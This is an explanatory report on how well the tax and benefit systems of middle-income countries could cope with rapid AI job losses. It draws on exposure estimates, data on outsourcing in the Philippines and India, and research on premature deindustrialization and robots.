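# State capacity and rapid AI job losses in middle-income countries

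## What state capacity means and how middle-income countries differ

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, chiefly to raise taxes, enforce laws and deliver payments and services. Proposals for helping people who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) tend to assume that governments have it. Unemployment benefits, retraining and cash payments all need a tax office that can raise the money and an administration that can find the right people. Middle-income is a World Bank category that includes countries as different as Togo and Brazil. Many of these countries collect little tax, insure only a minority of their workers and have tens of millions of people working informally.

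Nobody has yet observed large, rapid AI job losses in these countries. Any judgement about how their governments would cope therefore has to combine measurements of how their tax and benefit systems work now with inference from earlier shocks, such as factory closures and the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The parts of state capacity

*The Origins of State Capacity*, by the economists Besley and Persson, treats collecting taxes and enforcing citizens' contracts as abilities a government must build in advance. Standard economic theory assumes the government already has both.

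Fiscal capacity is how much tax a government can collect. In Besley and Persson's model, a worker can move into the informal sector, where she pays no tax but earns only a fraction 1 − τ of her formal earnings. If she stays in the formal sector, she keeps a fraction 1 − t of those earnings, where t is the tax rate. She stays only if t is no higher than τ, so the government cannot raise t above τ without losing her tax. If τ is 0.2, for example, any rate above 20% drives workers into the informal sector. Raising τ takes money and time because the government has to build a tax administration and a system for checking compliance.

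Legal capacity, which concerns property and contracts, limits the share of a borrower's collateral that a lender in the model can recover after a default. Governments raise it by building courts, employing judges and registering property. The two capacities tend to grow together. Reliable courts encourage lending, which increases output and gives the government more to tax, and a government that can tax the extra output has a reason to improve its courts.

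Fiscal and legal capacity both depend on past investment. In Besley and Persson's model, a government invests in one period without knowing how much revenue it will need in the next. A sudden loss of jobs would come in that second period, when the size of the tax office is already fixed. There is some historical evidence that emergencies can speed up this investment. Britain introduced its income tax in 1798 to pay for war with France, and pay-as-you-earn, under which employers deduct tax from wages, in 1944. Besley and Persson attribute this to war being a common interest of nearly all citizens. Farmers might not see a response to layoffs concentrated in call centres and offices as a common interest.

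The third part is administrative capacity. Besley, Persson and Dann (2021), in *Pillars of Prosperity*, call their version collective capacity and define it as the ability to turn resources into public goods and services. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, use the more common name and say it requires capable officials, technical competence, good records and reach across the whole territory and all social groups. (They also count coercive capacity, the ability to keep order and defend borders, which has less bearing on paying the unemployed.) For a government trying to help laid-off workers, administrative capacity means having their names, a way to get money to them and staff to correct mistakes.

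### How researchers measure it

The usual measure of fiscal capacity is tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The mix of taxes is also informative, because a customs officer can collect a tariff by watching goods come through a port, whereas an income tax needs trained staff and a system of withholding. Besley and colleagues found that the number of countries getting more than 40% of their tax revenue from trade taxes fell from almost twenty in 2000 to seven in 2010, which they interpret as a gain in fiscal capacity. They measure legal capacity with an index of legal quality from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, and collective capacity with an average of educational attainment and life expectancy.

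Education and life expectancy are outcomes that depend only indirectly on what officials do. They also reflect diet, family income and decisions that governments made decades ago. Researchers commonly infer state capacity from outcomes. Brambor et al. point out in *The Lay of the Land* that scholars have inferred administrative capability from vaccination rates and fiscal capability from the share of people in formal work. The second proxy would be badly misleading in an AI shock. If displaced clerks took up street trading, measured fiscal capacity would fall even if the tax office had the same staff, computers and powers as the year before.

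Hanson and Sigman also warn that judging a state by its effects on society can confuse choosing not to use power with being unable to use it. A government may collect little tax because its voters or richest families want it that way, or because its inspectors would fail if they tried to collect more. A low tax share doesn't show which is true, and the two problems call for different remedies. National scores also hide differences in how well a state's regions and agencies work. The same country may have an excellent central bank and no usable register of the poor.

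Hanson and Sigman's index, which Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) charts, combines 21 indicators but also stops in 2015, so it misses whatever governments have since gained from digital payments. The World Bank's governance indicators are more recent and include a score for government effectiveness, which now runs from 0 to 100 against fixed benchmark countries, according to the World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026). Neither index measures how quickly a ministry can get cash to a million new claimants, the ability a rapid shock would test.

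### Informal work, insurance and assistance

Informal work is paid work outside labour law, payroll tax and social insurance. It includes jobs in unregistered firms, off-the-books jobs in registered ones, and most self-employment in poorer countries. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* summarises the 2023 international statistical standard, which classifies a job by whether labour law, tax and social protection effectively cover it, in law or in practice. Government employees can therefore hold informal jobs, and more than half of public-sector workers in Cambodia and Timor-Leste do.

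Our World in Data (2026) describes informality as a feature of the job, so one person can move in and out of it, or do both formal and informal work in the same week. It also notes that statisticians count as employed anyone of working age who worked for at least an hour in the reference period, usually a week. A laid-off call-centre agent who sells snacks on two afternoons that week therefore counts as employed. In a country with a large informal sector, the unemployment rate can stay almost flat while incomes fall steeply.

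What a worker can claim after losing a job depends on whether the job was formal or informal. Social insurance pays benefits that people have earned through contributions, usually deducted by a formal employer, such as pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefit. Social assistance is funded from general tax revenue and requires no prior contributions; a cash transfer to poor families is the standard example. Insurance reaches people already in the state's records, while assistance can reach anyone if the state can find them and afford the payments.

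Tying social protection to payroll contributions may enlarge the informal sector. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that contributions make formal hiring more expensive, so employers hire off the books or not at all. This cannot be the only cause of informality. The same analysis cites the economists Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, who argue that informal firms are mostly small and unproductive and seldom become formal even when registration gets cheaper. If they are right, funding benefits from general taxation instead would protect more people without bringing many of them into the tax system.

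### The income groups in 2026

The World Bank sorts countries every July by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is GDP plus net income from abroad. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), lower-middle-income countries had a GNI per person between $1,176 and $4,635 in 2025, and upper-middle-income countries had between $4,636 and $14,375. These thresholds apply until the end of June 2027.

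Moving into a higher income group is weak evidence of what a government can do. In July 2026 Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam moved from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group. Viet Nam moved up through exports. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan moved up because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10% larger than they had thought. The revision did not improve Jordan's ability to collect taxes.

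The groups differ a great deal on average. Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks* (2026) gives the latest informality figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The informality figure for high-income countries is older and comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The coverage and spending figures are from around 2023 and come from the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*.

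| Income group | Informal share of jobs | People with at least one benefit | Workers with work-injury cover | Vulnerable people on social assistance | Social protection spending, excluding health (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.2% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 6.8% | 0.8 |
| Lower-middle | 83.4% | 32.4% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 4.2 |
| Upper-middle | 53% | 71.2% | 40.5% | 45.0% | 8.5 |
| High | 15.9% | 85.9% | 85.1% | 76.3% | 16.2 |

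Work-injury cover is the table's closest measure of social insurance among workers, since it usually comes with a formal job. The previous column shows that seven in ten people in upper-middle-income countries have some benefit, but that total includes people of pension age, nine in ten of whom get a pension. Workers there are much less well protected, and few of the unemployed receive any benefit.

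The ILO's 2023 figures, which appear in WIEGO's *Counting the World's Informal Workers*, put informality in upper-middle-income countries at 49.7%. The newer figure of 53% does not necessarily mean that work there has become less formal, because countries move between income groups and the ILO's estimates rest on national surveys that differ in design. Figures for social protection coverage are even less reliable, and the World Bank and the ILO define social protection differently. In the World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025*, one in four people in low-income countries benefit from social protection, while the ILO's figure is fewer than one in ten.

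Tax is the hardest capacity to compare across countries. In VoxEU's *State capacity and development clusters*, Besley and Persson describe struggling for years to find consistent tax data. Consistent data on tax and the other capacities now cover 67 countries over 25 years. Higher-income groups collect more tax as a share of GDP, but the share among middle-income countries ranges from around 10% to around a third, with many countries in the teens, so a group average would describe few of these countries well.

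### Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia

All three are now upper-middle-income countries, and an AI shock would meet a different state in each.

Brazil collects roughly a third of its GDP in tax, close to the level of many rich countries, so it has less room than most to raise taxes further. General taxation funds Bolsa Família, its cash transfer for poor families, which the Center for Global Development cites as proof that such transfers can reach informal workers on a large scale. Brazil has shown that a state can pay people even when it has no record of their employers. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 51.1% of jobs were still informal in 2025, according to Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*.

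The Philippines depends on selling labour to foreigners. According to the German research institute GIGA (2026), outsourced services, meaning call-centre, back-office and software work for clients abroad, bring in around 7.4% of GDP, and services as a whole employ over 61% of workers. Remittances, the money sent home by Filipinos working overseas, bring in a similar amount to outsourcing. They go straight to families, and the government taxes them mainly when the families spend them. Tax revenue as a share of GDP is in the teens. The outsourced jobs are formal and comparatively easy to tax, but they are also among the most exposed to AI.

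Indonesia collects little more than a tenth of its GDP in tax. BusinessWorld, a Manila newspaper, reported its income per person as $4,910 in the July 2025 classification, which puts it near the bottom of the upper-middle-income group. The Center for Global Development credits reforms of its social security agency, BPJS, with extending contributory cover towards the whole population without scrapping the old schemes. Low tax revenue still limits what the state can add. A cash programme that cost 1% of GDP would use about 3% of Brazil's tax revenue and roughly 9% of Indonesia's.

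### An invented country for the arithmetic

An invented country with fixed, round figures makes it easier to estimate the size of an AI shock and to check the sums. It has 100 million people, 70 million of them adults, and a GDP of $600 billion, or $6,000 a head, which would make it an upper-middle-income country. The government collects $108 billion in tax, or 18% of GDP, a share between Indonesia's and Brazil's. Twenty million formal workers earn $9,000 a year each, and 25 million informal workers earn $3,600 each. Informal work therefore makes up 56% of employment, a little above the average for upper-middle-income countries.

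Two shocks hit it, each over two years. The moderate shock removes 2 million formal jobs and the severe shock removes 10 million.

| | Moderate shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| Formal jobs lost | 2 million | 10 million |
| Share of all formal jobs | 10% | 50% |
| Annual wages lost | $18 billion | $90 billion |
| Lost wages as a share of GDP | 3% | 15% |
| Lost wages as a share of tax revenue | 17% | 83% |

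The wage figures exclude what people later earn in other work. The last row compares the lost wages with all the revenue the government collects before the shock, which funds schools, hospitals, police and debt interest as well as benefits. No government would try to replace lost wages in full. The severe shock is meant to find the point at which arrangements that can handle a bad recession stop working, and is not a forecast.

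Either shock would pass through the country in stages. Firms cut formal jobs. People without savings or benefits cannot stay idle for long, so many turn to informal work and compete with those already doing it. The government loses the income tax and contributions from the formal jobs, and some value-added tax (VAT) as households spend less. It then has to pay people out of a shrinking budget, and many of them are not on any of its lists. If its own money runs short, it needs outside money from remittances, foreign loans or aid. There will probably not be enough for everyone, so who gets help first becomes a political decision.

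## Which office and outsourced service jobs AI could displace

The AI systems in use in 2026 are best at reading, writing, programming and answering questions, so they threaten office jobs most. Economists have tried to count those jobs by measuring exposure, the share of tasks or jobs that a technology could take over or change. Estimated exposure is much lower in middle-income countries than in rich ones, but these estimates don't show how many exposed workers would lose their jobs. The best early evidence on that comes from outsourced services, where most of the work is exposed and trade associations publish headcounts every year.

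### From task scores to a national figure

Researchers start with a list of the tasks that make up each occupation. A payroll clerk, for example, checks timesheets, works out deductions and answers questions from staff. They score each task by how much of it AI could do, or how much time it could save, and average the scores to get one number for the occupation. Then they weight each occupation by the number of people who work in it. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, write a country's exposure as

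n = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

where e is an occupation's exposure, between 0 and 1, and c is the number of workers in it. They use the same e in every country, so all the differences between countries come from the mix of jobs.

Suppose 5 million of the invented country's 45 million workers have office jobs with an exposure of 0.6, 15 million work in shops and services at 0.3, and 25 million do farm or manual work at 0.15. The country's exposure is (3 + 4.5 + 3.75) / 45, or 0.25. Office workers contribute only 3 of the 11.25 in the numerator, although they are the most likely to be replaced. A country where every worker scored 0.25 would have the same exposure and might lose no jobs. Low-exposure work can also make up most of a real country's score. Murugan and colleagues' lowest score is Burundi's 0.14, and subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of it.

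*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study of 135 countries by ILO and World Bank economists, avoids this problem by sorting occupations into groups. It uses an ILO index based on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. The index's designers scored the tasks using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviewers and an AI model. Exposed occupations fall into four gradients, based on their average score and how much the scores vary between tasks. AI could do most of the tasks in gradient 4 jobs and some of those in gradient 1 jobs, where other tasks still need a person. The study treats jobs in gradients 3 and 4 as at risk of automation, and those in gradients 1 and 2 as jobs where AI is more likely to help the worker (augmentation).

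Even a gradient 4 score measures technical feasibility and does not forecast job losses. An employer may find that the software costs more than a clerk's wages. Averaging also treats tasks as independent. If one step in a chain needs a person, automating the others may make that person more productive without making her redundant. Cheaper work can also attract more customers. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* lists three possible results of exposure: AI takes over tasks, it speeds the worker up, or the employer reorganises the job around different skills.

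The scores have some predictive value. Murugan and colleagues found that a country with exposure 0.10 higher has about twelve times as much use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, per working-age person. This is evidence that people in exposed jobs use AI, but not that they lose those jobs. Even as evidence of use, it is weaker than it looks, because national income alone explains 77% of the variation in exposure and richer countries would probably use more AI anyway.

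### The estimates for middle-income countries

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could raise productivity in another 16.2%, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries (World Bank, 2026). The World Bank adapted these figures from Gmyrek and colleagues' work, so the two sources are not independent estimates.

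Most of the gap comes from the share of jobs that are office jobs. In Murugan and colleagues' data, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India. But India's office workers earn much more than its other workers, and white-collar work accounts for about 30% of the country's total wages. Losing office jobs would therefore reduce household income and the income tax base proportionally more than employment. It would also close off one of the few routes into the middle class. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as IT and finance provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

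An average across all low- and middle-income countries also understates the risk in the richer ones. Gmyrek and colleagues put about 10% of working women and 6% of working men in upper-middle-income countries in the two highest exposure gradients. Workers aged 16 to 35 are more than twice as likely to be there as those aged 56 to 65. At the rates for men and women, the invented country would have 2.7 million to 4.5 million jobs at risk of automation, compared with 2 million at the World Bank's 4.5%. The moderate shock of 2 million lost jobs would therefore eliminate roughly half to three-quarters of the jobs at risk in two years. The severe shock removes 10 million jobs, well above this range. An earlier ILO model found some exposure in 25% of jobs in upper-middle-income countries, which would be about 11 million jobs here. To cause the severe shock, AI would have to eliminate nearly all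 of them, including those where researchers expect it to help the worker.

Gmyrek and colleagues tested two adjustments to the standard scores, the first of which was for internet access. Almost all workers at risk of automation have a connection, even in poorer countries, because their jobs are already on computers. But in the countries studied, 67 million of the 442 million jobs where AI could help workers have no internet access, so losses could arrive before gains.

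The other adjustment was for the tasks workers do. Skills surveys from 46 countries show that workers in poorer countries do less analysis than workers with the same job title in rich countries, so a score based on Polish or American tasks overstates how much AI would change their jobs. This correction probably doesn't apply to outsourced services. A Manila agent who handles credit card disputes for an American bank does much the same work as an agent in Ohio.

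### What changes when the scores vary by country

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, score each task separately for each country. They used a small Google model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, to classify 18,797 tasks from the American occupational database O*NET in 124 economies, which produced more than 2.3 million labels. The model judged whether current technology could take over a significant part of each task, given the country's infrastructure, skills and wages. The share of tasks judged exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

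These percentages can't be compared with the World Bank's 4.5% because they are shares of a fixed list of tasks, regardless of how many people in the country do them. They also include automation by robots and ordinary software. In low-income countries, rule-based programs such as payroll software would automate more than half of the exposed tasks. AI is central to only about 35% of exposed tasks there, compared with more than 70% in high-income countries. Clerical work is exposed even in the poorest countries. A bank in a lower-middle-income country could cut many clerks with software that existed before ChatGPT.

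The country-specific labels seem more informative than fixed scores, since they predicted better in 11 of 12 countries in World Bank survey data on firms' use of technology. But a single model produced them, and nobody has checked most of them against actual workplaces in those countries.

Garg and colleagues found that countries with more informal work have fewer exposed tasks, but in a larger share of those tasks technology would replace labour without also helping the worker. Among countries with similar incomes, however, more informality goes with a smaller replacement-only share. The first result arises because poor countries have more informal work and also rely more on simple, labour-replacing software. The researchers suggest that formal employment may give firms more reason to automate by raising the cost of labour. If so, a government that brings workers into the tax and insurance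 system could slightly increase firms' incentive to replace them. A correlation across 92 countries can't establish that labour costs are the reason, and other explanations fit, such as formal firms keeping the digital records that software needs.

### Which AI the scores assume

| Measure | Who or what scored the tasks | Technology the scorers considered |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2024 | People and the AI model GPT-4 | Language models of about GPT-4's ability |
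| ILO index, 2025, used by Gmyrek and colleagues, Murugan and colleagues, and the World Bank | Polish workers, experts and an AI model | Generative AI tools as workers and experts understood them |
| Garg and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | "Currently available technology", including robots and ordinary software |

All of these measures lag somewhat behind the technology. Even the Atlas depends on what a small model learned about current tools before its training ended.

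The measures also mostly rate tasks one at a time. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, counted a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it took without lowering quality. When AI does only single tasks, someone still has to read the request, carry results from one task to the next and notice mistakes. AI agents carry out a series of steps on their own, and the best can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent that takes an insurance claim from first email to payment also does the work of connecting the tasks.

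AI agents would change the estimates mainly by moving jobs from the augmentation group to the automation group. If a quarter of the 16.2% of jobs that the World Bank puts in the augmentation group shifted, the share at risk of automation would nearly double, from 4.5% to about 8.6%. Drivers, cooks and farm workers would see much less change, and since they are the majority of workers in most middle-income countries, the share of jobs at risk would still be well below that of rich countries.

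The World Bank has modelled faster AI progress as an increase in the number of exposed occupations. In its moderate scenario, 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year, and the exposed share of employment in low- and middle-income countries reaches 25% in 2035. In its advanced scenario, where AI can also do manual work, the share passes 50%. Neither scenario covers how much of an already exposed job AI can do, which long-running agents change.

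The World Bank considers the speed of adoption more important than technical progress. In its surveys, 10% of firms in six developing countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand) used AI agents or automated workflows, compared with 24% in the United States. Slow adoption may well protect a clerk at an Indian or Mexican firm for some years. It protects an outsourced worker less, because that job depends on what the foreign client adopts. Among American firms with 20 or more workers, 42% already used these tools.

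### Outsourcing in the Philippines and India

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, up 4% from the year before, and earned more than $40 billion, up about 5%, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026). Contact centres and related business services provide 1.68 million of the jobs. Most of the revenue comes from exports. Daily Tribune's *IBPAP to tweak IT-BPM's growth forecast* (2026) puts the industry at over 8.5% of GDP, somewhat above GIGA's estimate.

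In July 2026 IBPAP, the trade association for the Philippine outsourcing industry, cut its targets for 2028. The original targets, set in 2022, were $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million workers (Zapanta, *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*). IBPAP (2026) now expects between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion in revenue and between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) attributes the cut to rapid adoption of AI and stronger competition from other countries.

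| | Workers (millions) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.82 | 38 | $20,900 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 40 | $21,100 |
| 2028, original target | 2.5 | 59 | $23,600 |
| 2028, revised low case | 1.85 | 43.3 | $23,400 |
| 2028, revised high case | 2.14 | 50.5 | $23,600 |

In the low case, the industry has fewer workers in 2028 than in 2025, even though revenue is 8% higher. But revenue per worker in both revised cases is almost the same as in the 2022 plan (last column). IBPAP has lowered its forecast of how much business the country will win, which could happen because clients automate work at home instead of sending it abroad, or because they choose another country. It has hardly changed its forecast of how many workers each million dollars of business will need, so it doesn't yet assume that AI will do much more of the work that Philippine firms keep. If AI does,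 even the low case may overestimate jobs.

India's technology sector is much larger. Its revenue should pass $315 billion after growing 6.1%, according to data from the staffing firm CIEL HR in IANS's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026). In the financial year to March 2026, permanent employment grew by 2.3% and contract staffing by 10.1%. CIEL HR supplies contract staff, so it has an interest in this trend. IT hiring was flat in January and March. In June it fell by 3%, while hiring for AI and machine-learning roles rose by 25%. Contract workers are easier to let go, so the industry could cut jobs more quickly than it has in the past.

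*Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the ratings agency Crisil expects slow growth in Indian IT revenue and headcount this financial year and next. Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026) warns of a shrinking pool of traditional work and lower margins for firms that keep competing mainly on low wages.

In India, the clearest change is in entry-level hiring. IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reports that demand for technology workers rose 10% over the year while entry-level IT roles declined. The World Bank's analysis of online job advertisements found that after ChatGPT appeared, Indian firms advertised fewer white-collar jobs that AI could readily do, and entry-level posts fell most. Across South Asia, monthly listings for the most exposed and replaceable white-collar occupations fell by about 20%, while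 total postings fell by 1.6%. Multinational companies and their suppliers cut back more than local firms, which is consistent with AI affecting companies with foreign clients first.

Large layoffs don't appear in either country's totals, but those totals are net of hiring, and a firm can dismiss software testers in the same quarter as it hires AI engineers. Firms can also shrink their junior workforce by not replacing people who leave, and call centres lose many staff every year. Governments would find these losses hard to see and compensate, since a graduate who was never hired can't claim for losing a job.

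### Why outsourcing has kept growing

Predictions that AI would wipe out Philippine outsourcing have been wrong so far. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, notes in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. He thinks the predictions had the economics backwards, and he attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes each call cheaper, companies may offer support to more customers, in more languages and at more hours.

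The Jevons paradox argument depends on the size of the productivity gain. In a study of one large call centre, generative AI helped agents resolve 15% more problems an hour. To keep the same number of agents busy, clients would have to send 15% more work, which is plausible over a few years. If an AI system handled 80% of calls without a person, clients would have to send five times as much work. Companies probably have some unmet need for customer service, but few have that much. The paradox may therefore explain growth while AI assists agents, but not once it replaces them.

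Slok also points to unemployment, which fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from about 7% to 6% in India between 2021 and July 2026. This is weak evidence because 2021 was a pandemic year and few people who fall back on informal work are counted as unemployed.

Slow adoption is another explanation. Revenue per worker in the Philippines rose by less than 1% between 2024 and 2025. If AI can raise productivity across the industry by about 15%, either most firms had not yet put the tools to full use or clients took nearly all the gain in lower prices. Low wages would slow adoption. Filipino call-centre workers earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, according to Rogelberg, while the American average is about $2,866. An AI system that saves money in the United States may therefore not do so in the Philippines, though this protection for Filipino jobs weakens as AI gets cheaper.

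Outsourcing may also still be growing because contracts delay job losses. They typically run for years, and a client may wait until renewal before replacing people with software. Buyers of freelance work can stop at any time. The World Bank reports that on one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the largest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. If contracts explain the difference between freelance work and call centres, call centres could also lose jobs in the next few years. But part of the difference may come from the type of work, since freelancers do more writing, translation and design than call-centre agents do.

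These explanations could all be true at once, for different kinds of work. Headcounts can't show how much each one matters, because nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without AI, as the economist JC Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). He also argues that the Philippine targets were lowered partly because the earlier plan was ambitious. Reaching 2.5 million workers by 2028 would have taken growth of 9.6% a year, while the new high scenario needs about 4%, close to the 3.7% he gives for 2025. He would watch young workers' employment for early warning. A Stanford study of American payroll data through June 2026 found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, mostly because firms hired fewer of them.

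Research on trade in services hasn't settled the matter either. *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade in Services*, a World Development Report background paper by Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar, studies evidence from the United States. The report itself, which Nayyar directed, describes the overall evidence as mixed. Some studies find that AI increases offshoring to developing countries by making workers there more productive, others find no measurable effect, and studies of online platforms find losses.

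Growth elsewhere suggests that foreign clients still want human agents. South Africa added 26,346 jobs serving clients abroad in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018, according to the industry body quoted in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Some of those jobs might otherwise have gone to the Philippines or India.

### American restrictions on offshore call centres

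Outsourced jobs could also disappear because of changes in American law. Punongbayan cites the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill in Congress and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, to bring call-centre work back to the United States. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the outsourcing industries of both countries were preparing to fight the plans.

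Restrictions could slow hiring before they take effect. Punongbayan thinks American companies may postpone expansion in the Philippines while they wait to see what the rules will be. This slowdown would look the same in the statistics as one caused by AI.

The two threats could also reinforce each other. Higher American wages normally discourage reshoring, the return of work to the customer's country. An employer that can't send calls to Manila has to choose between paying an American agent and using software, and the higher wage makes software the cheaper option. A law meant to bring jobs home could therefore create relatively few of them, while the Filipino agents would lose theirs in either case.

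Legal restrictions could also cut jobs faster than automation. Clients adopt AI contract by contract, but a rule can apply to all of them from the same date. If restrictions removed a quarter of the 1.68 million Philippine contact-centre jobs, 420,000 jobs would go, about seven times as many as the segment added in 2025. Clients in other large markets, such as Britain and Australia, might replace some of the lost work, though they would be making their own decisions about AI at the same time. The Philippine government has no vote on the American rules and would probably have little time to prepare for them.

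## What earlier losses of factory jobs show

Factory jobs in middle-income countries depended on decisions in richer ones before call-centre jobs did. These countries have been losing factory jobs to cheaper production abroad for decades, and economists have measured those losses in detail. The losses are the closest precedent for an AI shock, although they came more slowly than AI losses might and affected different workers.

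### The falling peak of factory employment

As a country gets richer, manufacturing's share of its jobs usually rises, reaches a peak and then falls as services grow. Premature deindustrialization is a fall that starts at a lower income level than it did in countries that industrialized earlier. The economist Dani Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, looked for it in 42 rich and poor countries, using data from around 1950 to the early 2010s. His regression has roughly this form:

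m = a + b₁ ln y + b₂ (ln y)² + c₁ ln N + c₂ (ln N)² + d

Here m is manufacturing's share of employment, y is income per person and N is population. The squared income term lets the share rise and then fall as income grows. The constant a, specific to each country, captures lasting differences such as geography. The constant d, specific to each period, captures changes common to all countries. If d becomes more negative over time, countries are industrializing less than earlier ones did at the same income.

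Rodrik estimates that manufacturing's share of employment, for countries with the same income and population, has fallen in every decade. After 2000, the average country's share was 11.7 percentage points lower than that of a comparable country before 1960. Manufacturing's share of output fell much less, by 3.5 points at constant prices. In a larger set of 87 countries, with data starting in 1970, the employment share has fallen by 6.5 points since the 1970s.

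Countries have also been reaching the peak sooner. Before 1990, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at 21.5%, when income per person was about $12,100 in 1990 dollars. After 1990 it peaked at 18.9%, when income per person was about $4,400. Rodrik acknowledges that 1990 is a somewhat arbitrary dividing line.

Almost all the lost jobs were low-skill. In a separate set of 40 mostly European countries, manufacturing's share of low-skill employment fell by 4 percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of high-skill employment rose slightly.

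### How countries import deindustrialization

The usual explanation for shrinking factory employment is that productivity rises faster in factories than elsewhere. Goods get cheaper, but customers don't buy enough extra to keep all the workers busy. Rodrik argues that this explains a large rich economy but not a small one, which has to sell at the world price. If a small country's factories become more productive and the price stays the same, they can sell everything they make, so they expand and hire. In his model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country rises when the following sum is positive and falls when it is negative:

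p + gₘ − gₙ

Here p is the yearly change in the world price of manufactured goods relative to other goods, gₘ is productivity growth in the country's factories and gₙ is productivity growth in the rest of its economy. Suppose gₘ is 3% and gₙ is 1%. If prices are steady, p + gₘ − gₙ is +2, and manufacturing gains workers. If better machinery abroad pushes the world price down by 4% a year, the sum is −2 and manufacturing loses workers, even though the country's factories are improving faster than the rest of its economy. Rodrik describes such countries as having "imported" deindustrialization. Many had also built up their industries behind tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s, and those industries lost their protected home market when the country opened to trade.

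Rodrik's regression contains no direct measure of trade or prices, so his argument depends on which countries lost most. Latin America's manufacturing share fell by 13.1 points more than income and population explain, while Asia's did not fall at all. Among the 42 countries, those that mainly exported manufactured goods lost 8.9 points and the others lost 12.0. In *Premature Deindustrialisation in the Developing World* (2017), Rodrik adds that countries with smaller manufacturing sectors moved further away from manufacturing, which also points to world prices as a cause.

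The Asian exporters show that premature deindustrialization is avoidable. But exporting seems to have protected output more reliably than jobs. In the larger data set, factory employment fell by about 7 points in both exporting and non-exporting countries, so the evidence that exporting protects jobs is weaker than the 42 countries suggest.

Another objection is that Rodrik's regression estimates what happened in the average country, so Mauritius matters as much as China. Factory work can therefore shrink in most countries while its share of world employment holds steady. If a country with a billion workers moved 2% of them into factories, the 20 million new jobs would offset a 10-point fall in the factory share of employment in twenty countries with 10 million workers each. Factory work would have moved rather than disappeared, but the twenty governments would still face the losses.

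If factories no longer take in large numbers of low-skill workers, services have to. In 2015 Rodrik doubted that they could, because services that countries can export, such as IT and finance, need skilled staff, and most others either have slow productivity growth or depend on local customers' incomes. According to the Center for Global Development, he has since argued that local services such as retail, hospitality and care will provide most future jobs, so governments should try to make them more productive. But these services still depend on local incomes, which would be a serious problem in an AI shock. Laid-off office workers would spend less in shops and restaurants just as more people looked for work there.

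### Studies of robots and reshoring

Rodrik's data can't separate one technology's effects from another's, so studies of industrial robots are useful because they look at a single technology. Several examine what happens to poorer countries when a rich one automates work it used to buy from them.

Mexico sends about 80% of its exports to the United States. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) compared 1,805 Mexican commuting zones, areas within which many people travel to work, between 1990 and 2015. He calculated each zone's exposure to American robots from how many robots each American industry had installed, how much that industry relied on Mexican imports, and how many people in the zone made exports in that industry in 1990. To remove any effect of conditions in Mexico on American firms' robot purchases, he predicted the American figures from robot adoption in nine European countries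 and a general measure of offshoring.

Faber found that the employment rate in a zone with average exposure grew 0.43 percentage points less over the 25 years. Across Mexico that comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. The effect appeared only after 2000 and was strongest among machine operators with little education. Exports and the number of exporting plants also fell, which is consistent with production moving to the United States or never leaving it. His measure of employment excludes the self-employed, so it counts a machine operator's move to street vending as a lost job.

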